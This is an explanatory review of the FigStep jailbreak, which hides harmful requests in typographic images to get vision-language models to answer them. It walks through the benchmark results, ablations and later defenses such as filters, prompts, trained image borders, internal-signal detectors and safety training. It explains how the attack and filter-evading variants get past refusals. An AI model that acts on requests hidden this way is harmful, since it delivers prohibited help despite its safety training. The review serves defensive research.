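# FigStep's Tests of Defenses and the Gap Between Text and Image Safety in Vision-Language Models

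## What FigStep found about safety in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually train its language part to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety alignment. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it learned to refuse.

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) introduced a jailbreak of the same name. The attack puts a harmful request in a typographic image, which is an image of written text, and adds a typed message that looks harmless. On average, the six openly available models tested gave prohibited answers to 44.80% of the test questions when the questions were typed and to 82.50% under the attack. This difference between how safely a model handles typed requests and the same requests in images is the cross-modal alignment gap.

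Yichen Gong and Delong Ran, both at Tsinghua University, share first authorship of FigStep, and five of their six co-authors also work there. Gong and colleagues first posted the study in November 2023 and published it in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in April 2025. They tested three defenses, judged all three inadequate, and concluded that developers need to train models to be safe across text and images together.

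### How the models of 2023 worked

Training a vision-language model from scratch is expensive, so most research groups combined an existing image encoder, which turns a picture into numerical vectors, with a language model that could already hold a conversation. They linked the two with a connector, which converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process.

In the first version of LLaVA, which Haotian Liu and colleagues presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector was a single learned matrix, *W*. Multiplying the encoder's image features, *Z*, by this matrix gives *H = W · Z*, a sequence of vectors with the same number of dimensions as the language model's word vectors. The language model therefore receives the picture as something like a run of extra words ahead of or beside the typed ones. For LLaVA-1.5, the version in the FigStep tests, Liu's group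 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the image resolution (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) still uses this model, with the same three parts, as a base for experiments.

Vision-language models differ in how much of the language model changes during visual training, which affects how to interpret FigStep's results. LLaVA's developers froze the encoder and updated both the connector and the language model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MiniGPT-4*, froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector. They trained it first on about 5 million image-caption pairs, which took ten hours on four graphics processors, and then on some 3,500 longer image descriptions, which took seven minutes on one. Both rounds taught the system to describe pictures, and neither was designed to teach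 it when to refuse. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *CogVLM*, kept the original language weights fixed but added new weights to every layer to process only the image features.

With any of these designs, a developer had some reason to expect refusals to carry over to images. The connector places the picture in the same space as words, and the same language model writes every answer, so a model that refuses a written request might also refuse image vectors with the same meaning.

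Gong and colleagues suspected that this was an "illusory safety guarantee". They argue that connector training gives image vectors the right meaning but doesn't ensure that they trigger refusals, which the language model learned from typed text alone. This is plausible given Wang and colleagues' observation that image features have no direct equivalent among word vectors and tend to drift away from the input that the deeper layers of a fixed language model normally receive. Wang and colleagues were explaining why simple connectors performed worse on tasks such as captioning, and did not discuss safety. But refusals also depend on the deeper layers responding to familiar input, so they could fail for the same reason.

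### SafeBench and its scoring

To test the idea, Gong and colleagues built SafeBench, a set of 500 questions on ten topics. They took the topics from the usage policies of OpenAI and of Meta's Llama 2 language model, wrote a description of each topic, and had GPT-4 generate 50 questions for each. For the more laborious experiments, they used SafeBench-Tiny, a 50-question subset with five questions from each topic.

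Seven of the ten topics cover familiar harms: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud, pornography and privacy violations. The other three are legal, financial and health advice. Companies restrict these because a model should not give tailored professional advice that no qualified person has reviewed, though the answers are often harmless. These three topics make up 30% of SafeBench, so a model that refused every question on the seven harmful topics but answered every request for advice would still show an attack success rate of 30%.

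The attack success rate is the share of test questions for which an attack obtains a prohibited answer. Gong and colleagues found automatic judges unreliable, so they had people judge the answers. GPT-4 tended to count a reply as a violation even when it only repeated the request or described the picture's layout. Ten volunteers, nine of them graduate students, did the scoring, and the team reviewed 66,000 responses in all.

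FigStep put each question to a model five times and counted the attack as a success if at least one answer was prohibited. This rule is sensible if the concern is a persistent user, but it raises the success rate. A model that gave a prohibited answer 20% of the time, independently on each try, would score 67%. On SafeBench-Tiny, a single attempt with FigStep succeeded on 82% of questions for LLaVA and on up to 60% for MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM. With three attempts, the success rate exceeded 80% for all three models. Repetition therefore inflates the success rate considerably for some models, but the attack also works without it.

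### Results on six open models

The six models were two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, three versions of MiniGPT-4 built on different language models, and one version of CogVLM. Five of the six use Vicuna, an open language model derived from Meta's first LLaMA or, in later versions, from Llama 2.

| Model | Language model inside | Typed questions | FigStep | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna 7B | 57.40% | 84.00% | 26.6 |
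| LLaVA-1.5 | Vicuna 13B | 45.40% | 88.20% | 42.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 23.80% | 82.60% | 58.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna 7B | 50.60% | 68.00% | 17.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna 13B | 83.40% | 85.20% | 1.8 |
| CogVLM | Vicuna 7B | 8.20% | 87.00% | 78.8 |
| Average | | 44.80% | 82.50% | 37.7 |

Results vary widely around the average, and the most informative result is for MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2. Meta had given Llama 2 Chat strict safety alignment, and it shows on typed questions, where this version had the lowest attack success rate of the three MiniGPT-4 models, 23.80%. Under FigStep, the rate rose to 82.60%. Visual training can't have caused this by weakening the refusals, because training MiniGPT-4 leaves the language model unchanged, and the refusals still worked on typed text. For LLaVA, whose language model did change during visual training, that explanation is harder to rule out.

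For MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2, the gap between typed questions and FigStep was wider on the seven harmful topics than on the three consultation topics. On the harmful topics, the model gave prohibited answers to 5.14% of typed questions and 76.86% under FigStep. On the consultation topics, it answered 67.33% of typed questions and 96.00% under FigStep. Most of the typed questions it failed on were therefore requests for legal, financial or health advice, and its overall figures understate FigStep's effect on the harmful topics, which matter most.

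By contrast, the score for MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 13B rose only from 83.40% with typed questions to 85.20% with FigStep, a difference of nine questions in 500, because the model already answered most of the typed questions. A small cross-modal alignment gap can therefore mean that a model is safe in both forms or in neither, so the gap has to be reported with the typed score. Factors other than refusal can also limit an attack. MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 7B had the lowest FigStep score in the table, 68.00%, even though its refusals were weak. It may have been worse at following what it read in the image.

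OpenAI's commercial models also showed a gap, though with lower attack success rates. FigStep raised the rate from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V and from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o.

### The same words as typed text and as an image

In the main comparison, FigStep puts the request in an image, but it also rewords the request and adds an instruction. A reworded request might well get past a model's refusals without an image. Gong and colleagues checked this with an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps parts of a method to see which of them matter. They used SafeBench-Tiny and three of the models: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2, and CogVLM.

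In the crucial condition, the model receives all of FigStep's words as typed text. The full attack uses the same words but puts the harmful part in the image.

| Model | Plain typed question | FigStep's words, all typed | FigStep's words, partly as an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32% | 60% | 92% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 18% | 30% | 90% |
| CogVLM | 10% | 0% | 82% |

The new wording accounts for 28 points of LLaVA's 60-point rise, and moving part of the text into the image accounts for the other 32. For MiniGPT-4, the wording adds 12 points and the image adds 60. Each of the 50 questions is worth two points, so small differences in this table mean little, but the image's effect is too large to be due to chance, at 16 questions for LLaVA and 30 for MiniGPT-4. These two rows are the study's best evidence that the form of a request matters in its own right. They also suggest that the 37.7-point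 average rise on the full SafeBench is partly an effect of wording.

MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 also resisted text-only jailbreaks fairly well. Gong and colleagues tested five such methods from earlier research on it, using questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware. Four of the five never succeeded more than 10% of the time on any topic. The fifth succeeded 52%, 22% and 54% of the time, respectively, compared with 82%, 38% and 86% for FigStep.

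CogVLM's increase from 0% to 82% looks the most dramatic but deserves the least weight. Gong and colleagues noticed that CogVLM coped poorly with questions that came without a picture, and kept replying that there was no information in the image. The judges could not count such a reply as a prohibited answer, so it counted as safe. But these replies were not refusals, and the resulting low rate does not show what the model would do if it understood the questions. The team reported this behavior for the plain typed questions, and it probably explains the 0% for the longer typed version as well.

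Wang and colleagues designed CogVLM to behave exactly like its underlying language model, Vicuna, when it is given no image, and Vicuna would not normally respond that a picture is missing. The chat version in the FigStep tests clearly behaved differently, perhaps because of how the typed questions were entered, which is one more reason not to read its low score as caution. The 87.00% in the main results is still a real finding about CogVLM's behavior with images, but there is no sound typed score to compare it with. Without CogVLM, the average on the full SafeBench goes from 52.1% with typed questions to 81.6% with image prompts, a rise of 29.5 points instead of 37.7.

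The ablation also showed that the high attack success rates depended on the combination of image and typed text, at least in the models tested. In two variants, Gong and colleagues kept the request in an image but removed or changed the typed text that went with it. LLaVA's attack success rate dropped to 4% and 0%, well below the 32% for plain typed questions. CogVLM scored 0% and 4%, and MiniGPT-4 scored 34% and 26%. Gong and colleagues explain that the models did not grasp what the user wanted when there was no accompanying text, and that a direct request to answer the question in the image was more likely to trigger a refusal. If they are right about the refusals, safety alignment did sometimes extend to text in images.

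Gong and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. For three of the harmful topics, they had GPT-4 write 50 harmless questions to compare with the prohibited ones. They put all the questions into each format, recorded the vector that the model's last layer produced for each query, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together. In MiniGPT-4, the typed harmless and prohibited questions formed clearly separate groups, but in FigStep's format the two groups overlapped. The team saw a similar pattern in LLaVA and CogVLM. One of the typed formats contained the same accompanying text as the attack, so that text cannot explain the overlap. The plots are consistent with the view that the models fail to distinguish harmful from harmless requests when they come in an image. They don't prove it, because a two-dimensional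 plot loses most of the information in such long vectors, and groups that overlap on the plot may still be distinguishable to the model.

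## The three defenses FigStep tested, and later tests of prompts and filters

Gong and colleagues tested three defenses, all of which leave the model's weights unchanged. An OCR filter screens the image before the model answers, an addition to the system prompt instructs the model to check the image, and random noise makes the image harder to read. The team tested the system prompt in a preprint from late 2023, then added the OCR filter and the noise for the third preprint version and the AAAI paper. All the tests on open models used the same versions of LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM as the ablation, and the attack success rates come from SafeBench-Tiny.

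### The OCR filter

An OCR filter extracts the text from an image and then uses a classifier to decide whether the text is harmful. Gong and colleagues extracted the text with EasyOCR, a free program, and reported an average success rate of 88.98%. Llama 2 Chat, used as the classifier, flagged only 40% of the text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30%.

If 88.98% is the share of images EasyOCR can read and 40% is the share of extracted texts Llama 2 flags, then EasyOCR reads about 89 of 100 FigStep images and misses 11. Llama 2 flags about 36 of the 89 and lets 53 through. With OpenAI's tool instead of Llama 2, the filter flags about 27 and lets 62 through.

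The AAAI paper doesn't give the denominators for these percentages. The 88.98% can't be a simple count of images from SafeBench or SafeBench-Tiny, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 500 or 50. It may be the average share of text that EasyOCR recovered. If the 40% and 30% refer to all images, the filter catches 40 or 30 in 100. If the 40% refers only to images EasyOCR could read, the filter with Llama 2 catches about 36 in 100. Perfect OCR would raise that to 40, while a perfect classifier would raise it to about 89. Either way, the filter misses more images because of the classifier than because of OCR.

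A toxicity classifier should not be expected to reach 89%, however, because SafeBench's requests for legal, financial or health advice need not contain anything toxic. A classifier that flagged every request on the other topics would score 70%. Llama 2 still did poorly by that standard, since it missed at least 30 of those 70 percentage points. This is odd, because the same language model inside MiniGPT-4 rarely gave prohibited answers to typed questions on those topics. A purpose-built classifier might well have caught more.

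Gong and colleagues measured how often the filter flagged the text but did not run the attack with the filter in place, so they have no attack success rate to compare with those for the other two defenses. As a rough estimate, if the filter blocked 36 images in 100 regardless of whether the attack would have worked, FigStep's average attack success rate on the full SafeBench would fall from 82.50% to about 53%. That would be a larger drop than the team found with either of the other defenses.

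FigStep's main objection to filters is that they don't fix the model. Anyone running an open model can switch the filter off, and an attacker can adapt to it. A low-visibility variant of the images still worked on all three models, with attack success rates between 52% and 68%.

Gong and colleagues also cite OpenAI's commercial models as evidence that a deployed OCR filter is not enough. OpenAI had said it used an OCR tool to look for harmful text in images, and they credited this tool with FigStep's lower success rate on GPT-4V. Their strongest variant, designed to get past such a filter, raised the rate from FigStep's 34% to 70% on GPT-4V and from 48% to 62% on GPT-4o. Both attacks had up to ten attempts per question on GPT-4V, so extra attempts don't explain the difference there. GPT-4V often answered harmful requests in images despite the safeguards around it. How much the filter contributed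 is unclear, because outsiders could not tell whether a given refusal came from the filter or from the model's own training.

### The system prompt

The added instruction told the model to check the image for text and to refuse to help if that text was harmful or violated safety policy. It had no effect on LLaVA and a moderate effect on the other two models. FigStep reports two sets of results, one scored by people and one by an automatic judge.

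| Model | Human-judged, without → with the instruction | Machine-judged, without → with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 92% → 92% | 72% → 68% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 90% → 80% | 72% → 64% |
| CogVLM | 82% → 64% | 64% → 48% |

In the machine-judged results, the instruction cut attack success by 4, 8 and 16 points, to 68%, 64% and 48%. These drops are close to the human-judged drops of 0, 10 and 18 points. Comparing the machine-judged results with the human-judged baselines would wrongly suggest drops of 24 to 34 points.

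The two later versions of the paper also differ on what these three figures measure. A table in the third preprint version gives them as results for ordinary FigStep with the added instruction, as above. In the AAAI text, Gong and colleagues describe them as results for the low-visibility variant with the added instruction. That variant scored 64%, 68% and 52% without the instruction, so on this reading LLaVA's rate rose by four points and the other two fell by four, a change of two questions for each model. The preprint's description seems more likely, because the drops it implies match the human-judged ones well, but the instruction was a weak defense on either reading.

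### Random noise

FigStep's third defense added heavy random noise to the images. The attack success rate stayed at 92% for LLaVA and fell from 90% to 86% for MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 76% for CogVLM. When noise was added to the images for 30 harmless questions, correct answers fell from 24 to 22 for LLaVA, from 15 to 13 for MiniGPT-4 and from 26 to 25 for CogVLM. Each of these changes amounts to three questions or fewer, so the test can't establish that noise blocks attacks or that it makes answers to harmless questions less accurate.

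It is not surprising that noise did so little, because FigStep and similar attacks work through the meaning of what the image shows, as *AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out. Noise can undo some attacks that depend on tiny, calculated changes to an image's pixels. To stop attacks like FigStep, it would have to make the text unreadable, and that much noise would also ruin many harmless images.

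### Better prompts

The AdaShield study gives stronger evidence for defense prompts than FigStep's own test did. Wang and colleagues retested FigStep's prompt on 430 SafeBench questions and compared it with two alternatives. One, a static prompt written by hand, tells the model to check the image for harmful text or objects and to consider the image and the typed message together. The model should say "I am sorry" if the request is harmful and carry it out otherwise.

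Their adaptive method has a second language model write the prompts. Whenever the protected model gives a prohibited answer, the second model receives that answer and the failed prompt, then writes a new prompt. The system stores each successful prompt in a pool, along with the query it was written for. When a user sends a new query, the system finds the most similar stored query and adds its prompt to the input. If no stored query is similar enough, it adds nothing.

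The table gives two attack success rates, one from a keyword search and one from a GPT model that rechecked the answers. The last column is the score out of 100 on MM-Vet, a set of harmless image tasks.

| Model | Defense | Keyword score | GPT recheck | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | None | 70.47% | 87.21% | 36.8 |
| | FigStep's prompt | 64.88% | 80.93% | 33.1 |
| | AdaShield, static | 26.05% | 35.58% | 35.2 |
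| | AdaShield, adaptive | 10.47% | 22.33% | 36.3 |
| CogVLM | None | 85.19% | 62.74% | 50.0 |
| | FigStep's prompt | 19.54% | 16.05% | 27.4 |
| | AdaShield, static | 0.00% | 0.00% | 45.9 |
| | AdaShield, adaptive | 0.00% | 0.00% | 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 13B | None | 95.71% | 3.33% | 14.8 |
| | FigStep's prompt | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.9 |
| | AdaShield, static | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.4 |
| | AdaShield, adaptive | 0.00% | 0.00% | 13.9 |

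The keyword score counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a phrase from a fixed list. Wang, Liu and colleagues list 42 phrases in *Appendix For AdaShield*, including apologies and ordinary words such as "avoid". A harmful answer that contains one of these phrases counts as safe, which may be why LLaVA's undefended score is lower on the keyword search than on the recheck. An irrelevant or garbled answer without any of the phrases counts as a successful attack.

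This second error explains the result for MiniGPT-v2. Its undefended score falls from 95.71% to 3.33% on the recheck, so the model hardly ever gave prohibited answers even without a defense. FigStep's prompt mostly replaced useless answers with apologies, and it did the same on harmless tasks, where the score dropped from 14.8 to 0.9. Keyword scoring also favors the AdaShield prompts, because they tell the model to use a phrase on the list. The recheck is more informative but also flawed, because the published procedure gives the judge the answer and the topic's safety rules but not the question.

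FigStep's prompt did little for LLaVA in this test too. On CogVLM it worked much better than in the original test, but it also caused severe over-refusal, cutting the model's score on harmless tasks by almost half. Differences between the two tests could explain the larger effect. Gong and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt and allowed the attack five attempts per question, whereas Wang and colleagues added the instruction to the user's input.

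Small changes in wording had large effects. Removing the sentence about carrying out harmless requests from AdaShield's static prompt lowered CogVLM's score on harmless tasks from 45.9 to 14.3. A shorter prompt that only told the model to check the image cut LLaVA's keyword score to 0.23%, compared with 26.05% for the full static prompt. But CogVLM's keyword score was 24.42% with the shorter prompt and zero with the full one.

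The adaptive prompts have the best results in the study, with attack success rates of 10.47%, 0% and 0% on the keyword score. Performance on harmless tasks barely drops because most harmless queries don't resemble anything in the pool, so the system leaves them alone. But the test conditions were favorable, because the team developed and checked the prompts on 70 other SafeBench questions in the same attack format, so the test queries were bound to resemble the stored ones. When the team protected LLaVA with prompts developed for CogVLM, its keyword score was 25.43% instead of 10.47%. A harmless request in FigStep's format would probably also resemble the stored attacks, and MM-Vet doesn't measure how often the system would refuse one.

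The study also included MLLM-Protector, an output filter from another group. It checks the model's answer with a harm detector and rewrites any answer it flags. On the recheck, it lowered FigStep's success rate only from 87.21% to 76.51% on LLaVA and from 62.74% to 54.42% on CogVLM. Wang and colleagues attribute the small reduction to the detector missing much of the harmful content. The filter also increased LLaVA's average response time on harmful queries from 9.4 to 16.0 seconds.

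### Trained image borders

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DAVSP*, retested the AdaShield prompts and added a defense within the image. Their visual safety prompt is a border of trained pixels around a slightly shrunken copy of the user's image. Training changes only the border and leaves the model's weights fixed.

To train the border, they first recorded the model's activations at a middle layer for 470 harmful queries that it reliably refused and 470 harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a direction, *v*, that represents harmfulness. For any query *x* with activation *h(x)*, the score *s(x) = v · h(x)* measures how strongly the activation represents harmfulness. They then adjusted the border so that harmful queries would score above one threshold and harmless queries below a lower one. A second training objective rewarded the right final answer.

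None of the training data came from FigStep, so this test is harder than AdaShield's own. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V3, scored the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 96% of a sample of 130. The table shows attack success rates, converted from the study's figures for the share of attacks each model resisted.

| Model | No defense | AdaShield, static | AdaShield, adaptive | Border plus static prompt |
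|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 57.0% | 55.8% | 36.6% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 26.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

AdaShield's prompts did much worse on LLaVA here than in the original study. The static prompt barely helped, yet on the smaller 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 the same prompt cut the attack success rate from 55.2% to 0.6%. An operator therefore can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on a closely related one. On Qwen2-VL, a newer model from Alibaba, nearly all of the protection came from the written prompt and little from the border.

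The border lowered scores on LLaVA-Bench, a set of harmless open-ended questions, from 69.8 to 63.6 for LLaVA and from 83.0 to 75.2 for Qwen2-VL. The static prompt alone lowered them to 63.6 and 73.6, so the written text may account for most of the loss.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ECSO, an earlier method in which the model checks its own answer for safety. If the check flags the answer, ECSO replaces the image with a written description and the model answers again. ECSO reduced FigStep's success rate on LLaVA from 57.0% to 19.2% with hardly any loss on harmless tasks. This fits Gong and colleagues' diagnosis, because ECSO moves the request back into text, where the model's refusals work better. Applying the border to every image and then running ECSO brought the rate down to 5.8%, with about the same loss on harmless questions as the border alone.

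### Reading the model's internal signals

A filter can also use the model's activations instead of extracted text. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected words that models often use in refusals, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and built a vector, *r*, that marks those words in the model's vocabulary. As the model processes a query, HiddenDetect converts the activation at each layer *l* into scores over the vocabulary, *h<sub>l</sub>*, and computes the cosine similarity *F<sub>l</sub> = cos(h<sub>l</sub>, r)*. This measures how close the model is to a refusal at that layer. The method combines the values from the layers that best separate safe from unsafe examples, and flags the query if the total exceeds a threshold.

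The study reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful query scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | FigStep's requests as text | FigStep's images | GPT-4V as detector, on the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.721 |
| CogVLM | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.698 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.645 |

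These results suggest that the models detect some of the harm in typographic images even when they answer. The signal is weaker than for typed text, so the cross-modal alignment gap may exist inside the models as well as in their answers. GPT-4V, used here as a guard model (a separate model that judges whether a query is safe), did worse than HiddenDetect on all three. But GPT-4V is a general-purpose model from 2023, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a current guard model built for images could do.

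HiddenDetect's scores measure detection, not how many attacks would still succeed with the detector in place. The choice of harmless examples may also have made detection easier. Jiang and colleagues took the harmless image queries from MM-Vet, whose varied image tasks look different from FigStep's uniform images of text. A detector could therefore score well by recognizing FigStep's format rather than harm. Such a detector would raise false alarms on harmless images of text, such as slides and scanned letters.

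## Whether safety must be trained on text and images together

Gong and colleagues argue that defenses outside the model, such as filters, can only be temporary and that developers have to change the training instead. The models carry out requests they read in images, so the image vectors must convey what a request means, but that isn't enough to trigger a refusal. They describe image vectors as "only semantically but not safely aligned" with text. Filters don't correct this flaw, so developers should align text and images together and use FigStep to check the result.

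The paper also suggests that safety training on text alone is likely to fall short because visual information isn't discrete. Typed text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, whereas an image vector can take any value. Images can therefore give the language model inputs unlike any in its text-based safety training.

The ablation supports the first half of this argument well. The conclusion about training goes further than the evidence, because Gong and colleagues didn't retrain any model. They showed that refusals a language model had already learned from text don't reliably carry over to images. They didn't test what happens when the assembled vision-language model gets new safety training, whether on text or on images, but later studies tried both.

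### What the embedding plots can show

The plots of the models' internal vectors are FigStep's most direct evidence for the diagnosis, but the two versions of the paper differ on what the plots show. In the AAAI version, harmful and harmless questions separate as typed text and overlap as images in all three models. The extended preprint reports this pattern only for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. In CogVLM, according to the preprint, no format separated the two groups, perhaps because that model's image and text parts are so tightly coupled. The preprint's account is more specific and fits CogVLM's trouble with typed questions, so the plots probably support the argument for only two of the three models.

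Clear groups on such a plot are fairly good evidence that the full vectors differ, but overlap is weaker evidence that they don't. A classifier trained on the full vectors would be a better test. HiddenDetect, the detector that uses a model's internal signals, is similar to such a classifier, and it did well above chance on FigStep's images in CogVLM. Despite the doubts about its harmless examples, that result is a reason not to read too much into overlap.

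The choice of layer matters too. Gong and colleagues used the last layer, just before the model produces its next word. If the model is going to answer harmful and harmless questions in the same way, their vectors may look alike at that layer even if they differed in earlier ones. The overlap would then be partly a result of the missing refusal. Separation does not guarantee a refusal either. When all of FigStep's words were typed, LLaVA's vectors formed clearly separate groups, yet the attack still succeeded on 60% of SafeBench-Tiny.

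### Safety training with images

The best evidence for joint training comes from VLGuard, a set of safety examples that combine images with typed instructions. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) took 2,000 images from existing collections, including hateful memes and bad advertisements, and had GPT-4V write instructions and answers for them. Each of the 977 harmful images comes with one instruction and an answer explaining what is wrong. Each of the 1,023 harmless images comes with two instructions, one harmless and one harmful, so a model can't learn the right answers from the image alone.

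This makes about 3,000 examples. The team added 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data and fine-tuned the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 on the combined set, which took less than an hour on two graphics processors. For comparison, they trained the same model on an existing text-only safety dataset with the same 5,000 ordinary examples. The table shows how often each version answered harmful requests.

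| Harmful requests | Original LLaVA | Text-only safety data | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 6.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Typed, with a jailbreak phrase | 78.27% | 8.90% | 13.08% |
| Typed, about a harmless image | 87.46% | 85.13% | 0.90% |
| Harmful image | 72.62% | 56.57% | 0.23% |
| FigStep | 90.40% | 87.00% | 0.00% |

Text-only safety training worked against harmful text prompts but did almost nothing to stop FigStep. More surprisingly, the model still answered 85.13% of the time when the harmful instruction was typed and the image was harmless. The refusals it learned from text alone apparently failed whenever a request included an image, even if the harm was in the typed words. VLGuard's training also worked on other models, cutting FigStep's success rate from 92.90% to zero on LLaVA 13B and from 93.60% to 2.00% on MiniGPT-v2.

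Training on VLGuard also made LLaVA refuse more harmless questions. Zong and colleagues measured this with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The original LLaVA answered 91.20% of them, and the VLGuard-trained version answered 80.80%. When the training left out the 5,000 ordinary examples, the figure was 41.60%. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, answered only 74.00% before its visual training, so 80.80% is not unusually low.

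XSTest's prompts are typed, however, and the study has no comparable test of harmless requests written in images. A model could reach 0% on FigStep by learning to refuse anything that looks like a FigStep image. Two facts count against this explanation. None of the training images came from FigStep, and when the team removed all privacy examples from the training data, the model still refused every privacy-related harmful image. But a score of zero is suspicious if the test included SafeBench's requests for legal, financial or health advice, which are often harmless. The scoring can't show whether the model refuses too broadly, because it only checks whether a reply contains a stock refusal phrase.

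### Unlearning with text alone

The strongest case for training on text comes from Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*. They reasoned that whatever form a request takes, the language model writes the answer, so it should be enough to stop the language model from writing harmful answers. Their method, textual unlearning, updates only the language model and uses only typed examples. Training minimizes a combined loss:

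*L = −0.5 · L<sub>harm</sub> + L<sub>refuse</sub> + L<sub>keep</sub>*

*L<sub>harm</sub>* is the usual training loss on harmful answers to harmful prompts. Because of the minus sign, training makes those answers less likely. *L<sub>refuse</sub>* trains the model to refuse the same prompts. *L<sub>keep</sub>* measures how far the model's word probabilities on harmless prompts have moved from the original model's, and minimizing it helps preserve ordinary behavior.

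The team compared several kinds of training for LLaVA-1.5 7B by testing the model on two sets of image-text attacks, with the safety classifier Llama Guard as judge.

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailbreakV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.69% | 37.50% |
| Unlearning on text | 7.52% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning on FigStep images | 28.47% | 21.03% |
| Fine-tuning on FigStep images | 61.11% | 38.22% |
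| Fine-tuning on varied image-text attacks | 7.86% | 6.79% |

Unlearning on text worked much better than unlearning on FigStep's images, and training took about 2 hours instead of 15. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using text rather than images, because FigStep's images are few and all in one style. Ordinary fine-tuning on a varied set of image-text attacks did nearly as well as textual unlearning. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute text's advantage over FigStep's images to how much harmful material the data cover. They didn't try unlearning on the varied image-text set, which would have been a fairer comparison.

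FigStep appears only in a small human evaluation in the appendix. Textual unlearning lowered its success rate from 53.84% to 5.7%, close to the 4.61% for the model that had unlearned on FigStep's images. Three volunteers each judged 252 answers across several versions of the model and three test sets. If the answers were spread evenly, each success rate is based on about 17 answers, so 5.7% may represent a single answer.

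This result still conflicts with the 87.00% that Zong and colleagues found after text-only training of the same model. The most likely explanation is the difference in training method. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse particular kinds of prompt, and a prompt in an image may not resemble any of them. Unlearning also penalizes the harmful answer, which is text whether the request is typed or shown in an image. On FigStep's images, unlearning generalized better than fine-tuning on the same data, which fits this explanation. The study's results tables do not include ordinary fine-tuning on the typed data, which would have tested the explanation directly.

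Textual unlearning may also have made the model less useful. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about images hardly changed, but a score that predicts how much people would like its written answers fell from 0.49 to 0.31. Neither metric measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### More varied typographic images

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) repeated textual unlearning with the same loss on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which connect images to language in different ways. On FigStep's 500 images, the attack success rate fell below 5% for all three models, according to both a keyword search and Llama Guard 4. This is much firmer evidence than the small human evaluation, and it means safety training on text alone can stop FigStep.

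After text-only unlearning, the models still failed to refuse most of another 90 typographic images, which the team made in 11 styles on topics that the unlearning data had covered. The team's own method, CrossInf, did better on some measures. It estimates which parts of the language model most affect behavior on images, then applies the same text-only unlearning to an adjustable number of those parts and freezes the rest.

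| Model | Standard: not refused | Standard: judged unsafe | CrossInf, best setting: not refused | CrossInf, usual setting: not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 16.3% | 47.1% | 62.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 57.7% | 19.2% | 13.5% | 63.5% |
| IDEFICS | 64.4% | 39.4% | 3.8% | 22.1% |

Balaji and colleagues conclude that most of the unlearned behavior came back, but counting every answer that isn't a refusal can overstate this, since some may be garbled or harmless. Llama Guard's figures can understate it, because the classifier missed 74% of the unsafe answers from unlearned models in the study's human evaluation. The true rates probably lie between the two columns, and how much protection they represent depends on how the original models would have handled the same images. The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 104, not 90, so the description of the test set is not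 quite accurate.

With CrossInf, Llama Guard judged no answers unsafe at either setting. Even a judge that misses 74% of unsafe answers would probably have flagged at least one if more than about ten of the 104 answers had been unsafe, so this looks like a real improvement. There is weaker evidence for the fall in unrefused requests, because the study highlights the setting that gave each model its lowest figure on this same test. At the settings used in the study's other experiments, InstructBLIP refused slightly less often than after standard unlearning.

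CrossInf also isn't purely a text method, because choosing which parts of the model to update requires a small set of images. The model never trains on these images, so this is a much weaker requirement than the joint training Gong and colleagues called for.

The reverse experiment is evidence against relying on images alone. After unlearning on image-text attacks, LLaVA still failed to refuse 40.3% of harmful typed requests, down from 73.6%, and Llama Guard classified 13.9% of the answers as unsafe, so a developer who trains on only one form of input has to test the other.

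### Refusals lost in visual training

Visual training may also have weakened the language models' original refusals of text questions. Zong and colleagues put text-only questions to vision-language models and to the language models they were built on. LLaVA 7B answered 26.5% of XSTest's 200 harmful questions, compared with 9.5% for Vicuna 7B, and MiniGPT-v2 answered 16.5%, compared with 3.0% for Llama 2. A classifier found 247 harmful examples in LLaVA's visual training data, but retraining without them lowered the share it answered only to 22.5%. Visual training apparently weakens refusals even when most of the data are harmless.

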